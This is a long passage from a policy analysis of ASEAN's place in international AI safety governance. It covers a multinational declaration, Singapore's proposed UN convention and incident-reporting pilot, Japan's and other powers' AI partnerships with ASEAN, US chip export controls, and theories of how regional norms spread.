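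The original signatories included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore to sign joint statement on AI safety with 21 other nations*. The president of the European Commission also signed, but nobody signed on behalf of ASEAN. The United States and China did not sign. Singapore was the only ASEAN member among the first signatories. The Straits Times called it the only Asian participant, which overlooks the Gulf states. Nine more countries joined soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

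The passage on access to expertise matters for countries without their own testing institutes. A rule that developers must test their models does little for a Cambodian regulator that can't interpret the results or find out whether the tests covered Khmer. By including capacity in a declaration about frontier risks, the leaders gave such countries a reason to support it. Kenya and South Africa signed, which shows that the subject appeals beyond Europe, but not who proposed the passage.

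Other groups are divided in the same way as ASEAN. South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, both BRICS members, signed the declaration, while China did not. In Africa, ten countries signed at WAICO's launch, and Sudan, Tanzania and Togo joined at the end of July. Some governments may have signed both texts, since neither prevents it.

### Singapore's proposal for a UN convention

On 26 September, five days after the declaration, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) reports that Balakrishnan considered it too late to ask for a pause in development because the United States and China were both accelerating, and that he instead wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*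 (2026) reports that he called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution.

A framework convention, such as the 1985 ozone convention, is a treaty that starts with general commitments and a way to add more. An AI convention could begin by requiring states to report serious incidents and meet regularly. Once governments trusted the tests used to evaluate models, a protocol could require developers to let outsiders evaluate any model above a set threshold. States that weren't ready for the protocol could still belong to the convention.

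Singapore has helped to build a voluntary system at home but also wants a global treaty. The two are compatible because a UN convention could reach foreign developers that a regional agreement can't, provided their home countries joined.

That condition is also the proposal's main weakness. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and a majority in the General Assembly can't force the United States or China to ratify one. A treaty may also be too slow. The General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention in December 1990, governments adopted it in May 1992, and it took effect in March 1994. Three years and three months was quick for a global treaty, but AI developers would release many new models in that time.

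Singapore has meanwhile promoted less demanding forms of cooperation. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, reports a speech by Tan Kiat How, a minister of state, at a forum on Singapore-China ties. Tan said that countries need not regulate AI in the same way, but should agree on how to evaluate models, when to apply extra safeguards, and how to report incidents. He added that they should keep communication channels open during intense competition. His examples of safeguards for a model with dangerous abilities included restricting the tools it can use and logging what it does.

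Tan's approach would let Vietnam keep its AI law and Singapore its voluntary frameworks while both used the same test for whether a model can assist a cyber-attack. It does not settle what happens if both countries agree that a model has crossed the threshold but only one restricts it. The model could then remain available in the other country, though the shared test would at least make the difference in their responses visible.

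At a virtual meeting hosted by the Finnish and Norwegian leaders in October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he argued that lessons from serious AI incidents should not stay within one country or company. His model was aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Interested countries would first test secure ways to share incident reports, then use the results to design a wider framework.

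A pilot like this can begin without the votes a convention needs, and it would reveal practical problems early. Suppose five countries exchanged reports for a year and found that companies reported minor faults quickly but waited for legal advice before reporting serious ones. The next version could offer confidentiality, or protection from some penalties, to companies that report quickly. The pilot would miss incidents in countries that stay out, but it would give treaty negotiators better evidence than they have now.

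### American opposition to global institutions

Washington rejects the argument that new risks need global bodies, at least in cybersecurity. At a conference in Singapore on 13 October, the White House national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that international institutions and global governance frameworks were too slow. He said the new reality required "trusted and willing partners" who would not wait for the "lowest common denominator agreement". He was speaking about cybersecurity, but his objection applies equally to frontier models that can carry out cyber-attacks.

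He also identifies a drawback of ASEAN's consensus rule, which can delay a warning procedure that a few countries with capable security agencies could agree on in weeks.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, argued the opposite at the same conference. He called for minimum testing standards, similar to those in accounting, and for certified independent auditors. He said every country should have basic safety infrastructure, whether it develops, borrows or buys its AI models. He considered ad hoc arrangements inadequate for sharing information about incidents, and pointed to a multilateral risk-management framework that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed in September.

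The disagreement is about speed and coverage. If an AI agent attacks a bank in Manila through servers in Jakarta, a group of trusted partners that excludes Indonesia might warn the bank but miss the servers. A system open to all 193 UN members would include Indonesia, but governments would hesitate to share details of an unpatched software flaw through it because attackers might obtain them. A workable design could send general warnings to everyone and technical details only to those who need them to fix the flaw.

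The United States accepts some talks with rivals. Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and promised further discussions on AI safety, and the two countries announced a dialogue on AI later that week. Unlike the Finnish-Norwegian declaration, such talks include the governments with the most influence over frontier developers. But they exclude ASEAN, even when the subject is a model that hospitals and banks across the region use.

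### Who joined what

The table shows where ASEAN's members stood on three initiatives. The column on the September declaration covers only the original signatories, and the last column covers the founders of the international network behind the ten-language test.

| ASEAN member | WAICO agreement | Finnish-Norwegian declaration | International testing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | Signed 31 July 2026 | No | No |
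| Cambodia | Signed at the launch | No | No |
| Indonesia | Signed at the launch | No | No |
| Laos | Signed at the launch | No | No |
| Malaysia | Signed at the launch | No | No |
| Myanmar | Signed at the launch | No | No |
| Philippines | Not at the launch | No | No |
| Singapore | Not at the launch | Yes | Yes |
| Thailand | Not at the launch | No | No |
| Timor-Leste | Not at the launch | No | No |
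| Vietnam | Signed 31 July 2026 | No | No |

The Business Times attributes the differences over WAICO to development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partnerships. Vietnam's case supports that explanation, since it signed the WAICO agreement only months after its EU-inspired AI law took effect. Laos had a practical reason to join, as it is working with China on its first large-scale AI system. The members do not divide neatly into a Chinese camp of seven and a Western camp of one, because three of them appear in none of the columns and can hardly belong to either.

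The initiatives also conflict less than their memberships would lead one to expect. Guterres welcomed both the Finnish-Norwegian declaration and WAICO, which he called a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. WAICO concentrates on cooperation and capacity, whereas the declaration calls for testing, verification and thresholds. A government could consistently support both if it wanted cheaper access to AI and stricter checks on frontier models.

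### One voice or several venues

Split membership in WAICO would hurt ASEAN most in a dispute over which institution should have authority. For example, the General Assembly might vote on whether to negotiate Singapore's proposed convention, under which a new institution would set testing standards. If China wanted WAICO to set them instead, the seven ASEAN members that have joined WAICO would have to choose between it and the proposal from Singapore, which chairs ASEAN's own working group. ASEAN might then agree only on a statement welcoming all international efforts, which would support neither side.

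A developer or foreign government that wants Indonesia's support could also offer it training or computing power directly, without persuading the bloc's other ten members. Some governments may therefore have made promises to outside partners before the WG-AI meets. This makes consensus harder, because a minister who changes position to compromise with neighbours also has to disappoint a partner.

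However, membership in several groups gives the region information that no single venue would provide. Singapore can learn about test methods from the international network and about incident reporting from the countries that join the pilot. Malaysia and Indonesia can find out what WAICO plans to offer and object early if a proposed standard wouldn't suit Southeast Asian languages. Singapore also belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. Larger states also work through several groups. According to Klerk.ru, Russia promotes its approach to AI through the UN Dialogue, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and ASEAN.

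The whole region gains these advantages only if members report back. The WG-AI could make reporting a standing item at its meetings, with one member responsible for covering each venue and writing a short note for the others. Singapore and Malaysia are well placed to begin because they have the most important roles in ASEAN's AI work. Singapore chairs the working group, and Malaysia, a WAICO signatory, is to host the safety network. Each would bring knowledge that the other lacks. Some discussions would have to stay confidential, but members could still report which subjects were coming up and when decisions were due.

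The split has probably done ASEAN little harm so far, because the bloc had no detailed common position on frontier AI to lose. The harm would grow if members tried to agree on a global institution, where their commitments could conflict. Incident reporting is a more promising subject for a first common request. It fits the 2025 supplement, the Finnish-Norwegian declaration and Singapore's pilot, and a WAICO member could support it without opposing China. ASEAN's leaders could ask developers to notify the safety network when a failure affects people in the region, and the chair could make the same request at the next UN Dialogue.

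## How partnerships with outside powers shape regional cooperation

Japan made two kinds of AI agreement in Hanoi in January 2026. Its communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, and ASEAN's digital ministers adopted a joint statement that touches on almost every part of AI policy. On the sidelines, Hayashi also made a narrower agreement with Cambodia's telecommunications minister, Chea Vandeth, to cooperate on a large language model for Khmer, according to The Nation, a Thai newspaper.

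Only two governments have to accept a bilateral agreement, so it can name a product and the ministries that will build it. An agreement with all of ASEAN is usually vaguer because it has to suit members as different as Singapore and Laos. But it also covers countries that the outside power might never have approached separately, and it lets the members bargain together.

Either form can provide money, computing power, models, training, test methods or legal templates. The partner can withdraw some of these more easily than others. The cuts to USAID showed how suddenly money can stop, and a supplier can close a cloud account or refuse to ship chips. But a model that Cambodia has downloaded, or a test method its officials have learned, stays in the country. Legal templates don't require a partnership, since Vietnam's legislators could read the EU's AI Act and adapt it.

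### Japan's co-creation initiative

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi proposed the initiative in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, the day ASEAN's leaders adopted their declaration on ASEAN AI Safe. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) is a one-page outline with four pillars, each containing two items:

- AI solutions: a platform for tackling social problems, and projects with companies through JICA, Japan's development agency.
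- Institutions: help with AI strategies and laws, and closer work through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a set of governments that support the G7's work on advanced AI.
- People: training and job matching, and cooperation on AI security.
- Infrastructure: research on models for local languages and cultures, and a platform for combining data.

Only one of the eight items in the Japan-ASEAN AI Co-Creation Initiative is directly about security, and its only example is cybersecurity. In the Japanese version, *日ASEAN・AI共創イニシアティブ* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025), the same item uses a word that normally means "safety". The drafters apparently saw no need to distinguish between protecting AI systems from hackers and protecting people from AI systems.

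The Japanese version also states Tokyo's reasons for the offer more openly. The ministry describes AI as a technology that now determines national power, and says it wants to help Japanese companies expand abroad and bring ASEAN's growth into the Japanese economy. The English outline omits all of this, as well as the aim of increasing ASEAN governments' autonomy in AI, which those governments might have welcomed.

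Japan's commercial motives don't make its offer a bad one. About 10,000 Japanese companies operate in ASEAN, according to The Nation, so Japan has a lasting reason to stay involved. But these motives probably affect which projects get support. Under an earlier Japanese programme, the consumer-goods company Kao Corp. is developing a model in Thailand that predicts the spread of mosquito-borne viruses. The appeal of that project to a company is clear, but a test of whether chatbots help scammers write in Lao would have no obvious Japanese sponsor.

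### The sixteen commitments

In January, the ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers (2026) set out 16 commitments that build on the initiative. The ministers "commit to" these points in the English text and "declare" them in the Japanese version, *安全、安心で信頼できるAIの推進に関する日ＡＳＥＡＮデジタル大臣共同声明* (2026). The content of the points matters more than this difference. Six of the 16 begin with "cooperate", and three others begin with "highlight", "reaffirm" or "recognise" and add little that is new. The ministers specified no funding amounts, deadlines or procedure for checking progress.

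The statement does cover some work on safety. The ministers agreed to deepen cooperation with the WG-AI on testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods, partly through an ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing. They also agreed to cooperate on a partnership programme, focused on capacity building, for ASEAN AI Safe. Both programmes could give the new network work to do before it has its own laboratories.

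The most specific task is to map the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct to ASEAN's Expanded Guide on generative AI. The ministers also want to map Japan's guidelines for business to both ASEAN guides. The resulting crosswalks could show what ASEAN has left out. For example, the Expanded Guide has no counterpart to the G7 code's provision on biological weapons, so that row of the table would be blank. ASEAN could use the blank rows as an agenda for its next revision. But officials could also hide the gap by matching the provision to a general principle such as "security and safety", so the value of the mapping depends on how closely the matched provisions correspond.

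Japan also offers a legal model. The ministers agreed to cooperate on legal and regulatory frameworks in ASEAN states, including risk-based approaches. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties for companies, so Japan will probably recommend lighter rules than those Vietnam took from the EU.

Much of the rest supports the building and use of AI, including data centres, digital networks, young developers, cross-border data flows and the exchange of experience. The accompanying work plan for 2026 has a similar balance. According to *Results of the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting with Japan* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, it includes a second in-person meeting of the Friends Group, language models, training, cybersecurity and Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks with compatible equipment from several manufacturers. The ministry's plan for the previous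 year, *日ASEAN デジタルワークプラン 2025* (2025), already listed a Japan–ASEAN technology fund as a source of support for joint work of this kind.

### The Khmer language model

Hayashi told reporters that many countries wanted a foundation for AI that "avoids excessive reliance on foreign systems". A Khmer model built with Japan would itself rely on foreign help, at least at first. Whether it makes Cambodia more independent depends on the terms. The project can continue after Japanese support ends if Cambodia has the finished model, its training text and engineers who can retrain it. If the model runs only on a Japanese company's servers, Cambodia will rely on one more foreign supplier. The Nation gives no budget, model size, licence or completion date.

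VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development*, a summary of an article from the Singapore-based site Fulcrum, describes the memorandum as modest in scale but important for a country that might not be able to build a model alone. That seems right as development policy, but it doesn't make the project a form of safety work. A model that writes fluent Khmer can help a fraudster impersonate a bank as well as help a clinic explain a prescription.

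Cambodia and Japan could agree on a set of Khmer safety tests before they release their Khmer model. They wouldn't have to start from nothing, because AI Forum Cambodia and AI Singapore are already working on another Khmer model. If both projects used the same private test questions, Cambodian officials could compare the results and use them to choose between the two models.

### Japan's November safety partnership

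At the ASEAN–Japan summit in Manila on 17 November 2026, Takaichi highlighted the launch of a Japan–ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership to address emerging risks, according to Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026). The partnership is the clearest case of an outside power setting up an arrangement with all of ASEAN specifically for AI safety.

The partnership with Japan still has little content. Kyodo, as relayed by the Russian outlet 72news, described it as an exchange of information and best practice. That information could be anything from conference slides to the results of a test that found a dangerous flaw in a widely used model. Japan has an AI safety institute, so it could provide such test results if developers' confidentiality terms allowed.

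Japan also made the partnership part of a broader strategic agenda. According to Jiji Press, the leaders' statement covered reliable supply chains for critical minerals and expressed concern about economic coercion, with China in mind. Such language may make it harder for some members to make full use of the safety cooperation. A government that has just joined WAICO can readily discuss chatbot tests with Tokyo, but it might hesitate if the partnership began to look like part of a campaign against Beijing.

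ASEAN members bring their own priorities. At the summit, Vietnam's prime minister, Le Minh Hung, asked for cooperation on AI governance, developing digital skills, linking start-ups and narrowing the digital divide, according to VietnamPlus' *PM calls for higher effectiveness of ASEAN–Japan cooperation*. Japan promotes AI adoption as actively as safety. VOV's *Nhật Bản chủ động thúc đẩy hợp tác AI với ASEAN* reports that Japan used its session at an ASEAN AI summit to propose wider use of AI in small and medium-sized businesses and to present Japanese AI companies working in the region.

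### What other powers offer

The other partners differ from Japan in what they supply and in how much of it concerns safety.

| Partnership | Recent step | Main content | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan–ASEAN | Safety and security partnership, November 2026 | Language models, training and test methods | Testing, benchmarks and code mapping, with few details |
| China–ASEAN | Year of AI cooperation planned for 2027 | Applications, open-source services and research links | Little so far |
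| US–ASEAN | Principles on online scams, November 2026 | Trade, energy, minerals and technology | Indirect, through fraud |
| Pax Silica | Launched December 2025 | Supply chains for chips and other inputs | Little |
| EU–Singapore | Arrangement on AI safety, November 2024 | Joint testing, benchmarks and research | Substantial in scope |
| India–ASEAN | Disaster statement, November 2026 | Training, early warning and coordination | Limited to disaster tools |
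| South Korea–ASEAN | AI initiative proposed November 2026 | Wider access to the benefits of AI | Unclear |

#### China

China's offer is mostly about putting AI to use. In September 2025, officials opened a China–ASEAN centre for AI applications in Nanning, in southern China. The centre is meant to provide open-source services, according to People's Daily Online's *China, ASEAN pledge to strengthen AI cooperation* (2025). Participants also proposed a regular meeting of ministers on AI.

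At the November 2026 summit in Manila, China and ASEAN designated 2027 as a year of AI cooperation, and Premier Li Qiang offered "AI plus" projects, which apply AI across ordinary industries. Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026) gives two examples of existing work. A Chinese border city and neighbouring Vietnamese provinces use a bilingual platform to detect disease early, and farmers in Laos and Cambodia use satellite images, drones and ground sensors to improve their crops. The newspaper is linked to the Chinese state and has every reason to choose successes, but its examples show what it considers a success, and neither project tests models for dangerous abilities. The summit documents it lists concern energy, forestry and the partnership's anniversary.

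ASEAN governments, too, have mostly asked for AI applications. SGGP's *Vietnam proposes stronger ASEAN-China cooperation in AI* (2026) reports that a week after the summit, Vietnam's deputy foreign minister, Nguyen Manh Cuong, proposed three priorities for AI cooperation with China: logistics, greener manufacturing and farming, and links between governments, universities and companies. In CNA's *Practical cooperation in digital domain, AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN, China*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, mentions the "responsible" development of AI but spends more time on productivity. It would therefore be unfair to blame China alone for the lack of safety work.

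A Chinese academic quoted by Global Times expects governance to become the second main area of cooperation and suggests that ASEAN countries take part in China's efforts to build international AI governance mechanisms. They would then be participants in a Chinese project, whereas Japan's January statement at least uses ASEAN's own guides as one of its starting points.

#### The United States and Pax Silica

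President Donald Trump told ASEAN leaders in Manila on 17 November that "super intelligence is going to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He presented AI as central to future cooperation, alongside minerals, energy and defence equipment, according to The Business Times' *Trump courts Asean leaders with minerals, energy, arms*. The summit's agreement, however, called for ten principles under which governments and companies would work together against online scams.

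The Straits Times' *Trump wants to make a pitch for the US in ASEAN* calls the agreement on principles for fighting scams relatively low-priority and says it avoided the region's most pressing AI concerns. That judgment is a little harsh, because fraud is among the risks ASEAN put first in its guidance, and AI makes scams cheaper to run. Still, the principles don't give the region access to American models or test results.

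Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, a narrower group that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The group treats safety mainly as reliable supply and protection from hostile suppliers, so a member could fulfil the group's purpose without testing how a model behaves.

#### The EU, India and South Korea

The EU has influenced the region more through its law than through any partnership with the bloc, as Vietnam's AI statute shows. The EU's closest formal cooperation on AI safety is with Singapore. The two also signed a binding agreement in May 2025, but it covers digital trade.

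India's statement with ASEAN, adopted in Manila on 17 November, is about disasters and is much narrower than Japan's. In its one passage on AI, quoted by IANS, the leaders agree to promote the "safe, responsible and ethical" use of AI for assessing risks, issuing early warnings and coordinating the response. The leaders also told ASEAN's disaster committee and its Indian counterparts to identify concrete activities and report on progress, an instruction that Japan's statement lacks. If a flood-warning model failed in a trial, the disaster officials would have a place to report it, although they would learn nothing about frontier models in general.

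South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed an AI Companionship Initiative. The Korea Times' *Lee pledges to expand AI, cultural cooperation with ASEAN* (2026) reports that he wanted everyone to benefit from advances in AI. His police project from the previous year suggests how such a proposal can become useful. It began as a call for closer coordination and now includes working groups, training and visits to anti-scam centres. The participants are also discussing a shared database. An AI initiative could follow the same path within a year if it began with a problem that officials already had to solve.

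### Singapore's agreements with other testers

Singapore has the region's most direct access to foreign safety expertise. In November 2024 it signed a memorandum of cooperation on AI safety with Britain, covering research, information-sharing and work towards common standards. Two weeks later it made an administrative arrangement with the EU's AI Office on joint testing, benchmarks, standards and research. Neither agreement is a legally binding treaty, but both sides have staff who can do the work. The agreements are therefore more likely to produce safety tests than a joint statement by twelve governments, most of which have no testing team.

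Singapore's neighbours are not parties to these agreements, so they benefit only if the results are shared more widely. Published methods are the easiest to share. For example, anyone in Jakarta can read the paper on the ten-language test that Singapore led and reuse its methods. Open-source tools are also easy to share across borders.

A country that receives confidential findings from an outside partner cannot freely share them with its neighbours. Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute tests a model before its release and discovers that the model can plan an attack on a power grid. The developer may have given access on condition that the institute shares the details with nobody, or only with named partners. If Singapore is a named partner, it might know about the danger but be unable to tell Malaysia, although the two countries' power grids are connected. The general test method could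 probably be shared, but Malaysia's grid operator would care more about the result.

Singapore could reduce this problem by asking for a standard clause when it renews its agreements. The clause would let it share non-confidential methods with the WG-AI and send urgent warnings to affected neighbours without revealing how the testers found the flaw. Singapore already has a channel as chair of the working group, and the testing programme in the Japan–ASEAN statement could provide another.

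Singapore appears to want to share more. It takes over the ASEAN chair in 2027, and its digital minister, Josephine Teo, has promised to invest more in resources for the region, including language models, governance toolkits and AI training programmes, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption* (2026). Her main priority, though, is to help small businesses, workers and governments use AI. Without a specific plan for sharing safety results, Singapore's neighbours may receive its software before they receive those results.

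### Do several partners preserve choice?

Teo has also argued for working with many partners. She considers it unrealistic for most countries to own every layer of AI, from chips to applications. In her view, they should make sure they can govern AI, choose their own technology partners and build strong industries at home. Diplomats call working with several powers hedging, because a country that does so loses less if one of them becomes hostile or unreliable.

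Fulcrum argues for Japan's initiative as a way to develop local talent and resilience instead of relying on foreign models. In VietnamPlus' summary, cooperation with Japan is a buffer against US-China rivalry, "at least temporarily", but cannot fully replace what those two countries supply. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, went further at the November summits and called for an independent ASEAN policy on AI, 72news reported.

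Hedging between outside powers already works fairly well for AI models. Recent versions of AI Singapore's SEA-LION build on open models from Google and Alibaba. If Google stopped releasing its models, AI Singapore could continue with Alibaba's and keep using the Google versions it had already downloaded.

#### The American chip rule

On 16 November 2026, the day before Trump met ASEAN's leaders, the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The department considers chips sent to these countries more likely than usual to reach China without permission. It included Singapore even though Singapore is a member of Pax Silica.

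The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* reports that the controls exempt companies headquartered in the United States, provided exporters meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian company would therefore need a licence to get chips for a data centre in Johor, while Amazon or Microsoft would not. HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* describes the result as a two-tier market. A Malaysian hospital that wanted to keep its patient records with a locally owned provider might find that an American one had newer chips and shorter delays.

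The department also restricted remote use. Data centres abroad will need a licence to give a company based in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres must also check who owns or controls their customers. The start date is the day of official publication according to Asianet Newsable, but 90 days later according to HeadTopics.

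Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said within two days that data centres should comply with the US rule, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Malaysia has a great deal to lose because it has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Wong said that Singapore could help American officials carry out checks on companies there. Governments promised compliance with the US rule in the same week, whereas ASEAN has spent years drawing up voluntary guidance for AI companies and nobody can say how many have followed it.

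US control of advanced chips is the best evidence for the argument that dependence narrows choice. Japan can help Cambodia build a language model, China can supply applications and the EU can inspire a law, but none of these replaces the chips. China makes its own AI chips, but its companies were renting American ones in Southeast Asia, which suggests that they too found the alternatives inadequate.

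#### What remains of the case for hedging

The chip rule affects some countries much less than headlines suggest. Nvidia attributes 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only about 1% of the chips are used there, HeadTopics reports. Wong thought Singapore could manage losing trade that passes through it and worried more about local companies' access to chips. American officials will judge applications case by case rather than ban sales, considering how well each country enforces export controls and works with Washington.

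That last condition gives Singapore a way to earn access, and on 17 November Teo and a senior American trade official agreed to work on practical arrangements for trusted users. It also lets the United States influence how Singapore supervises its own companies. China has already called the American rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. A government that satisfies one partner may therefore have to justify its decision to the other.

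Dependence on chips may matter less for AI safety than for industry. Training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips, but most tests on a finished model need only a small number. Language tests also depend on local prompts and reviewers, which would remain available even if the US restricted chip exports.

Good tests would also make hedging more practical. A Thai bank may want to move from an American chatbot to a Chinese or Japanese one, but switching is risky if the only evidence of safety comes from the suppliers. If ASEAN had its own tests in Thai, the bank could run them on all three models and see which gave the fewest dangerous answers.

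## Whether regional frameworks change global safety norms

If ASEAN wrote a good set of safety tests in Thai, and developers in California and Hangzhou began running them before every release without being legally required to, ASEAN would have changed a global safety norm. If the developers only mentioned the tests in a brochure for Asian customers, ASEAN would have gained little more than recognition. Most of the evidence about regional influence falls between these two cases, and theories of how norms spread help classify it.

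### Three accounts of how norms spread

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describe its life cycle in three stages. First, people with strong convictions ("norm entrepreneurs"), usually backed by an organisation, persuade some governments to accept a new standard. Once enough governments have accepted it, others imitate them in a "cascade" because they want to conform, look legitimate or think well of themselves. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

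The spread of a norm can shift abruptly from persuasion to imitation. Only twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, but about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The number of states supporting a ban on land mines rose from 60 in May 1997 to 124 that December. Finnemore and Sikkink conclude from such cases that this rapid imitation, or cascade, rarely begins before a third of all states have adopted the norm.

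ASEAN and Africa together have about 65 states, a third of the UN's 193 members. But some states matter more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it, as with the countries that made land mines. For frontier AI, the critical states are the United States and China. If all 65 governments agreed that developers should test models for dangerous abilities, most of those developers would still be under governments that had not agreed.

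In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Acharya objects that much of this research treats the spread of norms as teaching and overlooks what the recipients do. He proposes an alternative called localisation, in which local actors pick a foreign idea, reshape it to fit their existing beliefs and practices, and drop what doesn't fit. His main case is ASEAN, which considered two proposals from abroad in the 1990s. One was "common security", which came from Cold War Europe. ASEAN adapted it, began formal security talks among its members and anchored a new security forum for the Asia-Pacific. The other proposal would have loosened the rule against interfering in members' internal affairs, and it produced only some weak policy instruments.

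The 2024 ASEAN Guide fits the localisation account well. ASEAN adopted Singapore's procedures but left out the annex on audits for a regulator, which was of little use because ASEAN has no regulator. However, localisation describes how ideas enter a region, so it could explain the whole Guide even if ASEAN had never influenced anyone.

Acharya later described norms moving in the opposite direction. In *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011), subsidiarity means that weaker states make their own rules to protect their autonomy from stronger ones, and may then promote those rules abroad. His main example is the 1955 Bandung conference, where Asian and African leaders, led by India's Jawaharlal Nehru, opposed Cold War alliances such as the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. ASEAN chose a voluntary guide while EU lawmakers were reportedly lobbying its members for stricter rules. This partly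 resembles subsidiarity, though a bloc can protect its autonomy without changing anyone else's rules.

Promoting rules abroad may also create a rival norm instead of changing the existing one. *Alternate Norms*, a preprint, proposes that regional and global powers work through regional organisations to build parallel norms and institutions. A region could then have great influence and still leave developers with two competing standards.

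### Four tests of influence

These accounts suggest four places to look for influence:

- **Wording.** A global text takes over a phrase or provision that a regional body wrote first. Finnemore and Sikkink expect norms to leave "an extensive trail of communication", so successful persuasion should show up in documents.
- **Agendas.** An international meeting takes up a subject because a region pressed for it. Norm entrepreneurs often begin by naming a problem that others have ignored.
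- **Test methods.** Institutes or companies elsewhere adopt a region's way of testing AI, perhaps after adapting it to local needs.
- **Conduct.** Frontier developers do something differently because of a regional framework.

Changing developers' conduct is the hardest test for a regional framework to pass. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately separate a norm from the behaviour it is supposed to change, so governments could share a norm that developers ignore.

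### Wording in global texts

The *International AI Safety Report* is a good place to look for borrowed wording, because world leaders requested it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit and it draws on more than 100 experts. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give the Expanded Guide one sentence in their review of voluntary governance initiatives, describing it as guidance on general-purpose AI that should help ASEAN members align their policies. They don't adopt a definition or procedure from it or recommend it, though the report doesn't recommend any policies.

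Bengio and colleagues list the EU's code of practice, the G7 reporting framework, China's framework and companies' own safety frameworks among the changes in risk management since January 2025, but not the Expanded Guide. This may be partly because the Guide came out in the same month as the previous edition of their report. ASEAN also had no seat of its own on the report's advisory panel, although the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members, as did Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore.

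The World Internet Conference also gives the two ASEAN guides one sentence, in a survey that includes the Arab League's AI strategy and ethics charter. Both surveys show that specialists know about ASEAN's guidance, but neither shows that they use it.

Singapore has a slightly better claim to have influenced global norms. It gave its 2024 framework for generative AI the subtitle "Fostering a Trusted Ecosystem". Two years later, Bengio and colleagues wrote in an international report that a "trusted ecosystem", in which different organisations contribute complementary practices, may help to manage risks. They cited the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda from a conference Singapore organised. The phrase may well have come from Singapore's framework. But it imposes no obligations, and "trusted" is so common in AI policy that several writers could have chosen it independently.

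Some wording in regional texts also comes from global ones. According to Natorski, the 2025 Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence echoes the language of the UN's Global Digital Compact on the transformative power of technology. Similar wording in African and UN texts may therefore show the UN's influence on Africa.

### Agendas and the Singapore Consensus

ASEAN's requests for training, access to AI and a larger say in global talks are on many international agendas, but this is weak evidence of ASEAN's own influence because the African Union and the G77 make the same requests.

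The Singapore Consensus offers clearer evidence of agenda-setting. It lists technical research that scientists from rival countries and companies consider worth doing. Singapore organised the first meeting in April 2025 and a second on 18 and 19 May 2026. The second led to a new edition by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes.

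The organisers assembled a draft from the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent lists of research priorities. They sent it to a 14-member steering committee and all the participants, then revised it over several rounds to identify points of broad agreement. This method works well for finding what Chinese and American researchers both accept, but less well for introducing a concern that only Southeast Asians share, because those raising an unfamiliar idea have to persuade people who came to discuss something else.

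The first edition sorted research into three areas:

- Risk assessment measures how severe and how likely a harm is.
- Development covers ways to specify, build and check a safer system.
- Control means monitoring a system after release and intervening when necessary.

The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because misuse and malfunctions have increased despite efforts to prevent them. This area includes research on faster ways to patch software in critical infrastructure and better ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The document doesn't cover AI policy, so it doesn't recommend which of these measures governments should require.

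Participants concentrated on research that competitors can share with little disadvantage to themselves, which they call "areas of mutual interest". They compare it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. This approach gives a small country like Singapore a useful role, because it can host discussions between companies with frontier laboratories without having one itself.

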